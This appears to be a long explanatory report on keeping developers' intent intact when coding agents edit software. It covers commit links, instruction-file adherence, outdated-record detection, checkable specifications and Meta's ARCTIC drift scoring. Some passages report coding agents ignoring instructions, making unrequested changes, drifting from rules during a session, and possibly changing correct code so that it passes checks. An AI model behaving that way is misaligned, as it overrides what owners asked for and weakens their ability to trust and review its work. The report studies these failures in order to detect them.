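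Links connect a piece of code to its requirement and the tests for it. In Kiro, each task lists the numbers of the requirements it serves. Another method uses *trailers*, labelled lines at the end of a commit message. The students in *Is This Code Mine?* used a trailer called "Spec:" to name the specification behind each change. Version-control software can show which commit last changed a line, so a later agent can trace the line to that commit and then to the specification.

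In four of the students' projects, the trailers connected more than 90% of the lines to a specification. They connected 2% in a project called Trim, where 63 commits carried the label "Spec: none", and none in another, whose commits rarely had the trailer. Even complete links show only that somebody named a specification, not that the code follows it. And if an agent moves the code, tracing it leads to the commit that moved it, so the agent has to carry the old link over.

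A commit can also point to the conversation in which the agent wrote the code. Git, the most widely used version-control system, lets people attach notes to a commit without changing it. The conversation's identifier can also go in a trailer, a labelled line at the end of the commit message. The conversation may be the only place where a user mentioned a reason. It can also show that a document reflects little of anyone's thinking. In the recorded student sessions, students asked the agent to write a specification in 27 prompts. These prompts had a median length of 120 words, and the shortest was "you can write the spec".

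But raw conversations are long, and they may contain passwords or customers' details. They also preserve every abandoned idea and withdrawn requirement, so someone who searches the bank's conversations for the approval threshold will find both $100 and $250. The agent's explanations may also be unreliable, because a model can generate a plausible reason for a choice it made by default. It is therefore better to keep a short decision record, with the stored conversation as supporting evidence, than to rely on the conversation alone.

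### Instruction files

Most coding agents read a file of standing instructions at the start of each session. Claude Code uses one called CLAUDE.md, while AGENTS.md is a format shared by many tools. These files typically hold conventions, commands and rules for the whole project, and they are a natural place for a pointer to the decision records if the agent loads them. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested a version of Claude Code that did not load AGENTS.md by default, so the study had to import it through CLAUDE.md. Kiro calls its equivalent "steering", and according to Kiro's *Steering*, users can set a file to load always, under certain conditions or only on request.

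McMillan measured how reliably an agent follows a rule in such a file. The rule was to begin every new or changed function with the comment "// @tracked". It was trivial to follow and easy to check automatically, and no agent ever added the comment without the rule. Across 1,650 Claude Code sessions, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the study varied four features of the files:

| Feature | Versions | Functions that followed the rule |
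|---|---|---|
| Length of the main file | 25, 100, 250, 500 lines | 60%, 65%, 68%, 64% |
| Position of the rule | top, quarter, middle, three quarters, bottom | 68%, 63%, 64%, 64%, 62% |
| Number of files | one, two, four | 68%, 68%, 62% |
| Contradictory rule in a second file | absent, present | 64%, 64% |

None of these differences was statistically detectable. A further analysis gives evidence that length and contradiction have very little or no effect. For position and the number of files, the study can rule out only effects larger than about six percentage points. Shortening a file of 500 lines or fewer therefore probably does little to improve this kind of compliance, but that may not hold for a file of 5,000 lines.

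The order in which the agent wrote its functions mattered more. With each additional function in a session, the odds that the agent would follow the rule were about 5.6% lower. If an agent follows the rule 80% of the time and breaks it 20% of the time on its first function, its odds of following it are 4 to 1. Ten functions later, the odds would be 4 × 0.944¹⁰, or about 2.25 to 1, which means the agent would follow the rule about 69% of the time.

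The decline wasn't steady, though that calculation treats it as if it were. When agents built an analytics dashboard, the odds of following the rule fell by about 17% per function. When they added a login system, there was no overall downward trend. In sessions where the agent broke the rule, it typically first did so at the fourth function. It still followed the rule 55% of the time after that, so it hadn't simply lost the instruction. McMillan noticed the pattern only while analysing the data and leaves the cause open.

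The task affected compliance most. Agents followed the rule in 71% of functions for the new dashboard but in 45% when they reorganised an existing sidebar. Only one task involved changing existing code, so we can't tell whether agents generally follow instructions less often in such work. That would be unfortunate, because forgetting the original reasons does the most damage in old code.

McMillan recommends repeating the rule during the session and using an ordinary program to check afterwards that it was followed. This suits a comment with a fixed form, but a program can't as easily check whether an agent has respected the reason for a decision. Agents may also follow rules that require judgement at a different rate. McMillan tested only sessions with a single request and no compaction.

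### Records that go out of date

Agents change code quickly, and nothing forces them to update the text that describes it. An outdated value in a note causes no error, unlike a program's reference to a deleted file. Eisele describes repositories where the documents lag weeks behind the code after six months of specification-driven work. The agents come to rely on the code as the stronger signal and fail to update the specification. An agent that trusts the old text may change the program back to meet a requirement that the owner has dropped.

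*EA-Graph* (Hsu, Chi and Everett, 2026) proposes a method for detecting outdated records. It stores each claim with a *hash*, a short code computed from the content the claim depends on. If that content changes, so does the hash. Suppose an agent has checked that an online store charges ordinary and VIP customers correctly. It stores one claim with a hash of the ordinary rate, 0.10, and another with a hash of the VIP rate, 0.80. When a new version of the price table arrives, the software computes the hashes again. The ordinary rate still matches, so that claim stands. If the VIP rate has changed, the agent must check that claim again. If the new table refers to a VIP rate but doesn't include it, nobody can settle the claim, so EA-Graph marks it "unprovable" instead of leaving the agent to guess. The old code can stay in use in the meantime.

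Both rates are in the same file, so a hash of the whole file would flag both claims even if only one rate had changed. In the researchers' test projects, checking by file flagged about 88 of 96 behaviours, but only about 17 needed attention.

They generated seven such projects. In each, an agent maintained a translation of a reference program that it could read but not run. All 96 behaviours had matched an earlier version of the reference, but a new version changed about 18 values, swapped two steps in one behaviour and left out three definitions. The agent could not see the old version and had to classify every behaviour as unaffected, affected or unprovable. It worked under one of three conditions: claims tied to hashes ("anchor"), notes stating that each behaviour had passed a check and where ("prose"), or no record ("none"). The score combines the share of doubtful behaviours the agent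 found with the share of its warnings that were right, and a perfect score is 1.

| Record | Claude Haiku 4.5, median | Lowest | Claude Sonnet 5, median | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 1.00 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Prose | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| None | 0.29 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |

With Haiku, anchored claims did best in all seven projects, while complete and correct prose notes were not detectably better than no record. Sonnet often scored perfectly without help because it worked out the old values from the translated program, so there were too few differences for a statistical test to detect an advantage.

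In 13 of the 14 sessions with anchored claims, the agent's warnings were identical to the list produced by the hash comparison. In the other, the list was correct, but Haiku rejected most of it in its reasoning. So the experiment mainly shows that the comparison works and that agents usually accept its results, and it shows less about the agents' own judgement. Anchored claims also did little to improve repairs. With them, Haiku fixed a median of only 10% of what it could have fixed, and in one session it identified every doubtful behaviour but then broke the whole program. The experiment ran each condition only once per project, and the projects were invented, so their dependencies were tidier than those of real projects.

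The same technique could connect a decision record to the code it explains, although Hsu and colleagues tested claims about behaviour rather than reasons. If the shop's record had included a hash of the retry code, each of the three edits would have triggered a warning. But if the provider lowered its limit to 100 calls a minute, no code would change, so the hash would still match. The record would then be dangerously out of date, and readers would know to check for such a change only from its last line.

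### Whether specifications should outlive the change

Böckeler distinguishes three ways to use a specification. A *spec-first* team writes a specification for the task at hand and may then discard it. A *spec-anchored* team keeps it and updates it alongside the code. With *spec-as-source*, people edit only the specification and a model generates the code from it. Piskala (2026) uses the same three levels in *Spec-Driven Development* and treats code as a secondary product of the specification.

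Supporters of lasting specifications argue that code is a poor record of the reasons behind decisions (Red Hat, *uncomfortable truth about vibe coding*, 2026). Microsoft (2025) warns that if a team doesn't first decide what it is building and why, the codebase becomes the specification by default. The company Tessl has taken the idea of lasting specifications furthest. When Böckeler tried its framework, then in private beta, the generated files began with a warning not to edit them.

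Eisele takes the opposite view, that a specification should be a "change brief" describing the difference between what exists and what should exist next, and that most of it should be discarded once the change is released. Eisele would put lasting facts in forms that a computer enforces, such as tests, database constraints and access policies, because a failed check is harder to ignore than an outdated paragraph. Developers should also consider how the running code behaves, whatever the specification says, because after three years customers may depend on even a mistake.

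The disagreement depends partly on how faithfully a model can regenerate code. Böckeler got different code from the same specification on different runs, and had to add more and more detail to reduce the variation. She compares this with model-driven development, an earlier attempt to generate programs from formal models, which was never widely adopted for business software. Those generators were rigid but predictable, and she worries that specifications for language models could be both rigid and unpredictable.

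If the shop's specification included the retry limit and its reason, the limit would reappear in every regenerated version of the code, and none of the three agents could have removed it by accident. If the specification omitted the limit, the first regeneration would probably lose it, whereas an agent making an unrelated edit to the old code might have left it alone. Regeneration is riskier for programs that contain more undocumented decisions, so it suits new projects better than old ones.

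GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI*, which announced Spec Kit, calls specifications the "shared source of truth". But GitHub now advises existing projects to specify only the next change, which is close to Eisele's change brief. Spec Kit's *Spec Persistence Models* lets each team choose how to maintain its specifications and names the main risk of each option. A team that edits any file and reconciles them later may end up with contradictory documents. A team that keeps every old specification unchanged and adds new ones may scatter related decisions. A team that treats the specification as the contract and regenerates the plans may lose the reasons recorded in the old plans.

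Both sides accept that code alone can't preserve reasons. Eisele gives the example of an export that runs every night for a single customer, and keeps short decision records for such features. The argument for recording reasons is therefore stronger than the argument for keeping a full description of the program, which somebody has to maintain and which partly duplicates the code. ProjectGuard's separate lists of commitments and modules follow a similar division. The current tools are too new to provide much evidence on which approach preserves intent better over several years.

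### Edit history and provenance labels in documents

Documents have fewer of these records, but most word processors can keep an edit history. Tracked changes in Microsoft Word show the inserted and deleted text, the time and the account name. If a colleague pastes in a model's version of the engineer's report, the history will show, under the colleague's name, that a milder sentence replaced the one about the unsafe pump. It won't show whether the colleague disagreed with the warning, wanted a friendlier tone or never noticed the change. If the model rewrote the whole report, this change may also be hard to find among hundreds of harmless edits.

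Provenance labels record a file's history as it moves between programs. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media organisations. A C2PA label can record which software created or edited a file, what kinds of edit it made, which earlier files it used and whether a generative model was involved. The label includes a hash of the content and a digital signature, so a reader can detect later tampering. The signature identifies who vouches for the label, often a company or a program rather than the person who made the edit, but doesn't prove that the label is accurate. A program that doesn't support the standard may drop the label when it saves the file.

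Edit histories and C2PA labels can help an owner find the step where a meaning changed, but neither requires a reason for an ordinary edit. A comment attached to the engineer's warning would preserve more of the intent: "Keep this limit unless new tests show that the seal holds above 60 degrees." This would give the next editor, or a model that receives the comments along with the text, the reason for the warning and the evidence that would justify changing it.

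## Turning intent into specifications that can be checked

An automated check will detect a violation of the payment provider's limit even if nobody reads the note about the limit or remembers the reason for it. In March 2026, Lahiri proposed *intent formalization*, the automatic translation of informal intent into specifications that a program can check. This approach would complement tools such as Spec Kit, which leave their requirements in prose.

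### Four ways to check one limit

Checkable specifications range from single tests to whole languages, and the shop's limit of 200 calls a minute could be written in any of these forms. A *test* could simulate a one-minute outage with 50 customers and fail if the program makes more than 200 calls. This would have caught the third agent's edit, which shortened the wait between attempts to one second, but not the second agent's, because ten attempts at 20-second intervals exceed the limit only in a longer outage. Tests take little effort and work in any programming language, but each covers only the situation its author thought of.

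A *code contract* is a condition that the computer checks every time the code runs. The shop's program could count its calls over the past minute and refuse to make the 201st. This check applies in every situation that actually occurs, including long outages and busy days. It slows the program slightly, and somebody has to decide what happens to the refused payments. It also reveals a mistake only when it is about to do harm, perhaps months after the edit.

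A *logical contract* covers all possible runs of the code, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that the code can never break it. For the shop, the proof would fail even with the original code, because 70 customers a minute could cause 210 calls. It would succeed once somebody added the assumption that at most 66 customers pay in any minute. The proof would then have failed as soon as the second agent changed the number of attempts to ten. But the verifier can't check whether the assumption is true, or whether the provider's limit is still 200.

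Proofs used to take an enormous amount of work. Congdon (2025), in *The Coming Need for Formal Specification*, quotes figures from 2009 for seL4, the core of an operating system, which had 8,700 lines of code and a proof that took 200,000 lines and 20 person-years. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to greatly reduce this work, because a model can keep generating attempts while a small, reliable proof checker rejects every invalid one.

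The most complete form is a *domain-specific language*, a small language for one kind of task, with a generator that turns each description into code. The shop could declare that payments get three attempts, 20 seconds apart, and never edit the retry code by hand. If the generator has been proved correct, the code will always match the declaration. But someone has to build the language and the generator first, which is worthwhile only for a kind of program that many people need. A wrong number in the declaration will still end up in the code.

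### Soundness and completeness

When a model writes the specification, the specification can be wrong too. Lahiri calls a specification *sound* if it accepts every correct result and *complete* if it rejects incorrect ones. Nobody can try every possible result, so researchers estimate both properties with a set of tests. A specification is sound for a test set if it accepts the correct output of every test. To measure completeness, the researchers replace the correct outputs with wrong ones and calculate

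completeness = wrong outputs rejected ÷ wrong outputs tried

Neither step involves the program itself, so a team can take both before anybody writes it.

Suppose a function should return the numbers that two lists have in common, each only once. For the lists [1,2,2] and [2,2,3], the correct output is [2]. A weak specification might require that every number in the output is in both lists and that none is repeated. A stronger specification also requires that every number the lists have in common is in the output.

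| Output | Correct? | Weak specification | Two-way specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| [2] | yes | accepts | accepts |
| [] | no | accepts | rejects |
| [2,3] | no | rejects | rejects |
| [2,2] | no | rejects | rejects |
| Completeness | | 2 out of 3 | 3 out of 3 |

Both specifications are sound on this test. The weak one accepts the empty list because an empty list contains no number that could break either condition. A verifier would therefore certify a program that always returns an empty list.

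Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, found that a specification GPT-4 had written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, accepted incorrect outputs. Researchers had reviewed it by hand and labeled it "strong", their top rating. In one test, the correct output was [4,5], but the specification also accepted [4] and [5], and its completeness was only 0.6. Another "strong" specification, for a function that finds the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, accepted any answer at least as large as the true one.

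The method also found mistakes in the tests. A specification for cubing a number failed the soundness check because a test gave the cube of 5 as 25. The tests and the specification are both attempts to write down the same intent, so a disagreement between them shows only that at least one is wrong.

The scores also depend on which outputs are tried. If the wrong outputs in the table had been [1], [2,3] and [2,2], the weak specification would have scored three out of three. Similarly, a specification can be sound on a few tests and still reject correct outputs on others. One that required the output to contain exactly one number would pass the test above but reject the correct answer for [1,2,3] and [2,3,4].

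Lahiri's prototype could assess 64 of 153 Dafny specifications. Many of the others failed because the prototype couldn't read the files properly, but some exposed a harder problem. To confirm that a number is not prime, for example, the verifier has to find a smaller number other than 1 that divides it, and it may not find one even when the specification is correct.

### Postconditions written from comments

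A *postcondition* is a checkable statement about a function's output that must hold whenever the function finishes. The two conditions on the shared numbers are postconditions that a program can check as it runs. *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could write postconditions that detect real faults. The study used 525 faults from Defects4J, a collection of historical faults in Java projects with the faulty and repaired versions of each program. For every function changed by a repair, GPT-4 and a smaller model, StarChat, wrote ten postconditions from the comments and some surrounding code. In half of the runs, the prompt also included the faulty function.

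A postcondition counted as catching a fault if it held in every test of the repaired version and failed in at least one test of the faulty version. Across both models and both kinds of prompt, the postconditions caught 64 of the faults, about one in eight. The best single combination, GPT-4 prompted with the faulty code, caught 47, or 9%.

One fault was in a function that wraps text to a given width. Its comment described the width as "the number of characters to display per line", but the code indented later lines too far, making some too long. GPT-4 used only the comment to write a postcondition that no line may exceed the width. The intent was already in the comment, but no program could check it in that form.

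However, the researchers needed the repaired version to sort good postconditions from bad ones, and a developer looking for an unknown fault doesn't have it. In the best combination, a single postcondition had a 39% chance of compiling and being correct according to the tests, and about a third of all postconditions compiled but were wrong. A developer who ran them all would probably find that most alarms came from a bad postcondition rather than a fault. These models are old, and newer ones should produce fewer false alarms.

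A correct postcondition can also be too weak to be useful. For example, the postcondition "true" holds for every program, so it is always correct but never catches a fault. In a separate test on short Python functions, postconditions that only checked the type of the result (such as a list or a number) rejected 14% of the faulty programs that models had written. Postconditions that required part of the result to equal a calculated value rejected 82%.

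### TiCoder's questions to the user

If only the user knows what the function should do, a system can ask, but it should choose its questions well. TiCoder, from Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, asks about inputs on which plausible programs disagree. It works like this:

1. The user describes a function, and a model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of candidate tests.
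2. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate.
3. For each test, it divides the number of candidates in the smaller group (those that pass or those that fail) by the number in the larger group. It shows the user the test with the highest score.
4. The user says whether the test is right, wrong or undefined, meaning that the function should never receive such an input.
5. TiCoder discards the candidates that contradict the answer, and then returns to step 3 or stops.
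6. At the end, the user gets the approved tests and the remaining candidates, with those that pass the most generated tests at the top.

Suppose ten candidate programs are meant to return the numbers that two lists share. For [1,2,2] and [2,2,3], six return [2] and four return [2,2]. A test that expects [2,2] scores 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67, because four candidates pass it and six fail. If all ten return [2,3] for [1,2,3] and [2,3,4], a test that expects [2,3] scores zero, because the user's answer wouldn't help choose between the candidates. TiCoder therefore shows the user the first test. A user who wants each shared number only once rejects it, and TiCoder removes the four candidates that returned [2,2].

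The method can't ask about an assumption that all the candidates share, such as the missing approval rule in the bank's reversal button.

Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder with 15 programmers, nine from academia and six from industry. In each of three tasks, the programmers had to find the one correct program among five, or say that there wasn't one. Without TiCoder, they answered correctly 40% of the time. When they first judged two tests as right or wrong, they answered correctly 84% of the time and reported less mental effort. The time they took didn't differ detectably.

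The effect is large, but each percentage is based on only about 15 answers. Part of the effect may come from the shorter list, because correct answers about the tests left three or four programs to choose from instead of five. The researchers told the participants what each function was for, so the study shows that TiCoder helps people recognise code that fits a known purpose, which is easier than working out what they want.

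In a third version, participants had to supply the correct output themselves. Their success rate was 64%, but the difference from the 40% without TiCoder was not statistically significant. In one question, the correct output was the smallest number missing from [1,2,4,6], counting from 0. Everyone who was shown the answer 0 approved it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. After such a mistake, TiCoder discards every correct program, so the researchers recommend letting users skip a question. They also warn that users might have approved a 3 if TiCoder had suggested it.

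A larger test of TiCoder used the reference solution instead of people to answer its questions, so the answers were always correct. On one set of short Python problems, GPT-4's first choice was correct 67% of the time without questions and 82% after one right-or-wrong question. Four more questions added about two percentage points. Real users make mistakes, so these gains are an upper limit.

### From an internet standard to a proved program

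*3DGen* (Fakhoury, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) turns the prose of public standards for network messages into parsers that check whether an incoming message is well formed. Parsers are a common source of security holes because attackers control their input. Agents based on GPT-4 translate each standard into a domain-specific language called 3D. An existing tool, EverParse, then generates C code from the 3D description and proves that the code accepts exactly the messages the description allows.

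The proof doesn't cover the step from the standard to the description, so 3DGen tests that step. A solver finds messages that a description accepts or rejects, and Wireshark, a widely used program for analysing network traffic, labels each one valid or invalid. The agents revise the description until it matches the labels. The solver can also find a message on which two descriptions disagree, much as TiCoder finds a test that divides its candidates.

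For nine of 20 message formats, the agents produced a description that agreed with all the labels. For the other 11, the labels conflicted with the standard, usually because Wireshark accepts messages that the standard forbids. After two of the researchers corrected the labels by hand, the system succeeded on all 20. One correction required a judgement about intent. The standard for RTP, a format for sending audio and video, defines version 2 but doesn't explicitly require parsers to reject other versions. The agents assumed that parsers must reject them, and the researchers agreed.

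Experts had already written 3D descriptions for seven of the formats. The generated descriptions were equivalent to the experts' for two formats and exposed mistakes in the experts' versions for three more. For the last two, TCP and IPv4, the generated descriptions agreed with every label but lacked some necessary constraints. EverParse would have turned them into parsers that were proven to match them but accepted messages they should reject. When the researchers generated tests for IPv4 from the experts' description, the agents found the missing constraints, but most formats have no expert description to compare with.

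### What a proof leaves open

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, so even if proofs become easier to produce, a person still has to confirm that the specification matches what they meant. *AuXSpec* (2026) argues that writing specifications becomes a more important barrier as models get better at writing code and proving it correct.

Models have trouble writing a faithful specification even when the intent is stated precisely. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 581 competitive programming problems and asked for formal conditions on the valid inputs and correct outputs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 77.8% of the problems, and the other leading models of the time succeeded on 51 to 58%. The models often failed to specify problems for which they could write a correct program.

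The paper illustrates the possible mistakes with a simple task, finding the first position of a number in a sorted list, or returning −1 if the number is absent. A specification can forget that the list must be sorted, or forbid repeated numbers that the problem allows. It can also accept any position of the number instead of the first, or reject the answer −1. (Agarwal and colleagues use the terms the other way round from Lahiri. They call a specification sound if it accepts nothing incorrect and complete if it accepts everything correct.)

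The researchers found such mistakes by turning each specification into a program and running it on the competition's own tests and on inputs that competitors had designed to break each other's solutions. A model acting as judge missed 26% of the failures this procedure caught. Checking that a specification compiles is weaker still. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) points out that a compiler finds errors of form but can't establish that the specification matches what the user wanted.

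Some researchers try to validate specifications without human review. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) has a model formalise the same request independently in two languages and accepts the result only if a solver proves that the two versions are equivalent. This should catch translation errors, but it can't catch a requirement that is missing from the request, because both versions will omit it. *AfterVibe* (2026) counts a specification as correct if a model can regenerate equivalent code from it. This is useful for testing whether a specification captures an existing program, but if the program is wrong, the specification will be wrong in the same way.

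A person who reads the specification may also miss the mistake. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions with generated postconditions and asked whether each postcondition was correct. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct ones but only 49% of the incorrect ones, no better than chance. They were about equally confident in both cases. Plain-language explanations didn't help overall, and poor explanations made people more confident than no explanation.

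One of the incorrect postconditions was for a function that returns the numbers two lists share. For [1,1,2] and [1,4] the correct result is [1], but the postcondition compares it with [1,1] and rejects it. This mistake is much easier to see in the example than in the formula, so showing the owner a few results that the specification accepts and rejects is probably better than asking them to approve the formula. TiCoder's good results with right-or-wrong questions also support this, although nobody has compared the two approaches directly on the same specifications.

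### Checks that agents write for real projects

Most of the code that agents maintain lacks the clear boundaries of competition problems and short functions. *SpecGuardBench*, from October 2026, tests whether agents can write faithful checks in 13 real Python projects. In each of 291 tasks, an agent gets one requirement in plain language, the project's code and an implementation of the requirement. It has to write checks for the requirement and inputs to run them on.

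The researchers then ran the checks on several versions of the code: the original implementation, alternatives that differed only in ways the requirement allows, and one version that violated the requirement. A set of checks counted as faithful only if it rejected the version that violated the requirement and accepted all the others.

| Agent | Violations detected | Violations missed | Valid code rejected | Faithful checks |
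|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 74% | 26% | 15% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 82% | 18% | 23% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65% | 35% | 21% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67% | 33% | 27% | 45% |

The detection rate alone is misleading because a check that rejects every program detects every violation. GPT-5.6-sol detects clearly more violations than GLM-5.3, but it also rejects valid code more often, and the two produce faithful checks at the same rate. DeepSeek-V4-Pro detects about as many violations as Claude Opus 5 but produces fewer faithful checks. For an owner, a false alarm can do more damage than wasting time. If a check for the bank's approval rule also requires the exact wording of an error message, an agent that improves the message will fail the check. The agent may then change correct code to pass, or learn to treat the check as unreliable.

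Missed violations were mostly subtle. For example, one method in a plotting library should return a modified copy of a plot and leave the original unchanged. The violating version returned a copy but also altered the original, so a check that only tests whether the result is a new object would accept it. For three of the four agents, most missed violations went undetected even when the researchers supplied inputs known to expose them. In those cases, the checks were too weak for more inputs to help.

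The agents also tended to copy the code they saw. On 100 of the tasks, the researchers repeated the experiment with the violating version as the example, without telling the agents that it was wrong. The share of faithful checks fell by 19 to 31 percentage points, even though the agents had instructions to follow the requirement rather than the code. Claude Opus 5 detected 66% of the violations when it saw correct code and 33% when it saw the violating code. Konstantinou and colleagues found the same weakness in tests written after faulty code. This weakness is a good reason to have an agent write the checks before the code exists, or without access to it.

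The miss rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary faults, because the researchers kept only violations that the projects' own tests had failed to catch. The false-alarm rates may be too low, since the researchers tried each set of checks on only a few valid alternatives. Every task also began with a clear requirement about a single point, which is more than most owners provide.

### Systems without an agreed specification

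All of this assumes that an intent exists to be formalised. In *Specifications Don't Exist*, Galois, a formal verification company, argues that nobody can write a precise and coherent specification for most systems. A web browser, for example, has no exact definition of what it is supposed to do. Compilers, cryptographic libraries and parsers are exceptions, and they account for most of the famous successes of verification. In a blog post, Keles adds that most programs don't even have an informal specification, so their implementation serves as the specification.

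Galois spent several years trying to formalise the PDF format. PDF has an official standard, but PDF readers also try to open files that break it, because users blame the reader if a file doesn't open. Each reader repairs the mistakes slightly differently. Galois's formal specification ended up describing neither what real readers do nor what anyone had agreed they should do.

Companies have a similar problem with their own systems. According to Galois, a client asked for a specification may produce two slides or 7,000 pages. When the engineers find that the system contradicts the document, the client may reply that it doesn't matter, or that the company changed that behaviour six months ago. When the engineers ask whether the system should allow some unusual case, the client often hasn't thought about it. As Galois points out, a better model can't settle such questions, because it can't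 tell people what to want.

Kleppmann accepts that defining the right properties will be the hard part, but considers this far easier than writing the proofs by hand. That answers an objection about effort, whereas Galois mainly objects that the agreement itself is missing. Lahiri's approach avoids part of the problem because it doesn't require a full specification. A team can start with a few tests where a request is most ambiguous and add stronger specifications only where a mistake would be serious. Galois comes close to this position, since it grants that most systems have a core that follows some specification and that a test is useful immediately, even though it describes only one case.

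An unusual case is worth asking about even if the client has never thought about it, because otherwise the agent will choose a default. A formal question at least shows that the decision is open. If the client doesn't care about the outcome, a good specification should allow any behaviour in that case.

Partial specifications leave the rest of the system unprotected, as in the case of the key-value store that stored nothing. Lahiri notes that most results so far concern self-contained functions, whereas real software has shared data, operations that run at the same time and a long series of changes to existing code.

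The bank could require that no reversal above $250 takes effect without a supervisor's approval, whichever page the request comes from, even though it could never specify its whole system. If the program checks this when it changes the account, the rule also covers the new page for bulk reversals. Someone at the bank still has to state the rule and update the check when the threshold changes.

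## Comparing a change with what was asked for

A reviewer can compare what a change does with what someone asked for, even if nobody has written a check for the requirement. With a coding agent, the request is recorded in the conversation and the change in the diff. But agents produce diffs faster than people can read them, so companies have started using models to make the comparison.

Meta introduced one such system, ARCTIC, to its engineers in stages in spring 2026. *From Code Review to Code Critique* explains how it works and reports tests of its parts.

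### How ARCTIC scores a change

ARCTIC measures drift in three steps:

1. A model infers the developer's intent from the conversation with the agent, the title, summary and test plan of the change, and linked documents such as task descriptions. It does not see the code.
2. An agent describes the diff as a numbered list of changes in plain language. It does not see the conversation, the summary or the test plan.
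3. A model compares the two. It decides whether the diff fully, partly or never meets each intent, looks for harmful changes that nobody requested, and gives a score from 0 (full alignment) to 100.

The second step is a form of *back-translation* that turns the code back into a description. Round-trip tests of document editing also convert a result back, but into a copy of the original document. The description should contain only facts about the code, while the inferred intent should contain reasons. If an agent adds a five-second timeout to a call to an outside service, the timeout belongs in the description, and the intent is to stop the program from hanging when the service doesn't respond.

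ARCTIC keeps the inputs separate because a model that sees both the request and the code may distort its account of one to match the other. Suppose the bank asks for a supervisor's approval on every reversal above $250, and the agent adds the check only to the page for single fees. A model that reads the request before describing the diff may write "requires approval for large reversals", which hides the omission. A model that reads the code before inferring the intent may conclude that the bank meant only single fees. With separate inputs, the intent covers every reversal above $250 and the description covers only one page, so the third step can find the difference.

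The separation isn't complete, because the conversation includes the agent's own replies, and an agent may also write the title and summary. If it reports at the end that "the fee page now requires approval", the inferred intent may narrow to what the code does.

ARCTIC distinguishes two kinds of drift. In the first, the agent *did not follow instructions*: it solved the wrong problem, ignored a constraint or left something out. In the second, it made *unrequested changes*, even if it also did what the developer asked. ARCTIC penalises unrequested changes only if they are risky or clearly out of scope, so it does not penalise a useful extra safety check.

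*Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026), an earlier Meta study, used model-based classifiers on about 43,000 real sessions and found ignored instructions in 16% and unrequested changes in 6.6%. Both were less common with Claude Opus 4.5 (13.2% and 5.2%) than with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (18.7% and 6.6%), and are probably rarer with current models.

The online shop's retry limit shows which losses this method can find. The second agent was asked to stop confirmation emails from getting lost, but it raised the number of attempts for payments as well as emails. A description of that diff would mention payments and the request didn't, so ARCTIC would have a good chance of detecting the change. The third agent was asked to stop the checkout from hanging, and it shortened the wait. Here the request and the description match, and neither mentions the payment provider's limit, so the score would probably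 be close to zero.

### Agreement with human scores

On 121 AI-written diffs, the inferred intents had an F1 score of 0.86. F1 combines precision (the share of inferred intents that were right) and recall (the share of true intents that the model found), each of which was about 0.88. A simpler, single-prompt version scored 0.84 and used less than a sixth of the tokens.

A member of the research team, rather than the developers, supplied the "true" intents after reading the same conversations and documents as the model. The result therefore shows that a model can extract the recorded intent about as well as a careful reader. A rule that nobody at the bank had mentioned would be missing from both the model's list and the researcher's.

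For the drift score, people rated another 118 diffs on the same scale, which has five levels:

| Drift | Score | Diffs | Share ARCTIC put at this level | Share of ARCTIC's labels that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None ("perfect alignment") | 0–10 | 24 | 83% | 95% |
| Minor | 11–25 | 18 | 78% | 58% |
| Moderate | 26–50 | 20 | 35% | 33% |
| Significant | 51–75 | 25 | 36% | 47% |
| Major | 76–100 | 31 | 84% | 79% |

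ARCTIC chose the right level for 76 diffs, or 64.4%. Its weighted kappa of 0.907 looks much better, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This version of kappa penalises each error by the square of its size, so a miss by one level counts as 1 and a miss by four levels counts as 16. A system that makes many small errors but few large ones can therefore score highly. Kappa also depends on the sample, which here had many diffs at both extremes. The same errors would probably give a lower kappa in everyday work, where most diffs should be near the good end.

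ARCTIC put only 16 of the 45 diffs with moderate or significant drift at the right level. These diffs do part of what the developer wanted, such as adding an approval check to one page but not another. This weakness matters more than the average suggests, because developers need the most help with partly correct changes and can usually recognise a completely wrong one themselves.

### Results from use at Meta

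Engineers could rate the inferred intents they saw, and 101 of 112 ratings (90.2%) were positive. These ratings come from engineers who chose to respond, and a wrong intent is easier to notice than a missing one.

Meta also examined whether authors improved their code after seeing the code's drift score. Among 193 diffs whose earlier version had scored above 25 and whose intent had stayed about the same, the next version scored 11.8 points lower on average. Some of that fall is probably an artefact, because a diff included due to a mistakenly high score will tend to score lower the next time.

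The score fell by 5.76 points more in the 94 cases where the author had seen it than in the other 99. This is weak evidence that showing the score helps. Authors chose whether to use the interface that displayed it, and those who did may have been more careful anyway. The reported p-value of 0.026 comes from a one-sided test, which checks only for a larger fall. A two-sided test would give about 0.05, and a second test that requires fewer assumptions about the data gave 0.063. A lower score also doesn't guarantee better code, since authors can aim to lower the score rather than improve the code.

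If a change had low drift and no other warnings, its author could confirm that it was correct and release it without a colleague's review. Meta has attributed no defects to these self-reviewed changes, but developers reverted 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of standard changes. The paper calls this acceptable for an early version. It doesn't report how many changes were self-reviewed, so we can't tell whether the difference is due to chance.

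The two results are compatible, since developers also revert changes for reasons other than defects. The finding of zero defects is still the weaker reassurance, because faults can go unnoticed for a long time and the rollout had been running for only a few months. The changes had also passed ARCTIC's checks, so we would hope to see fewer reverts than usual.

### False alarms when serious drift is rare

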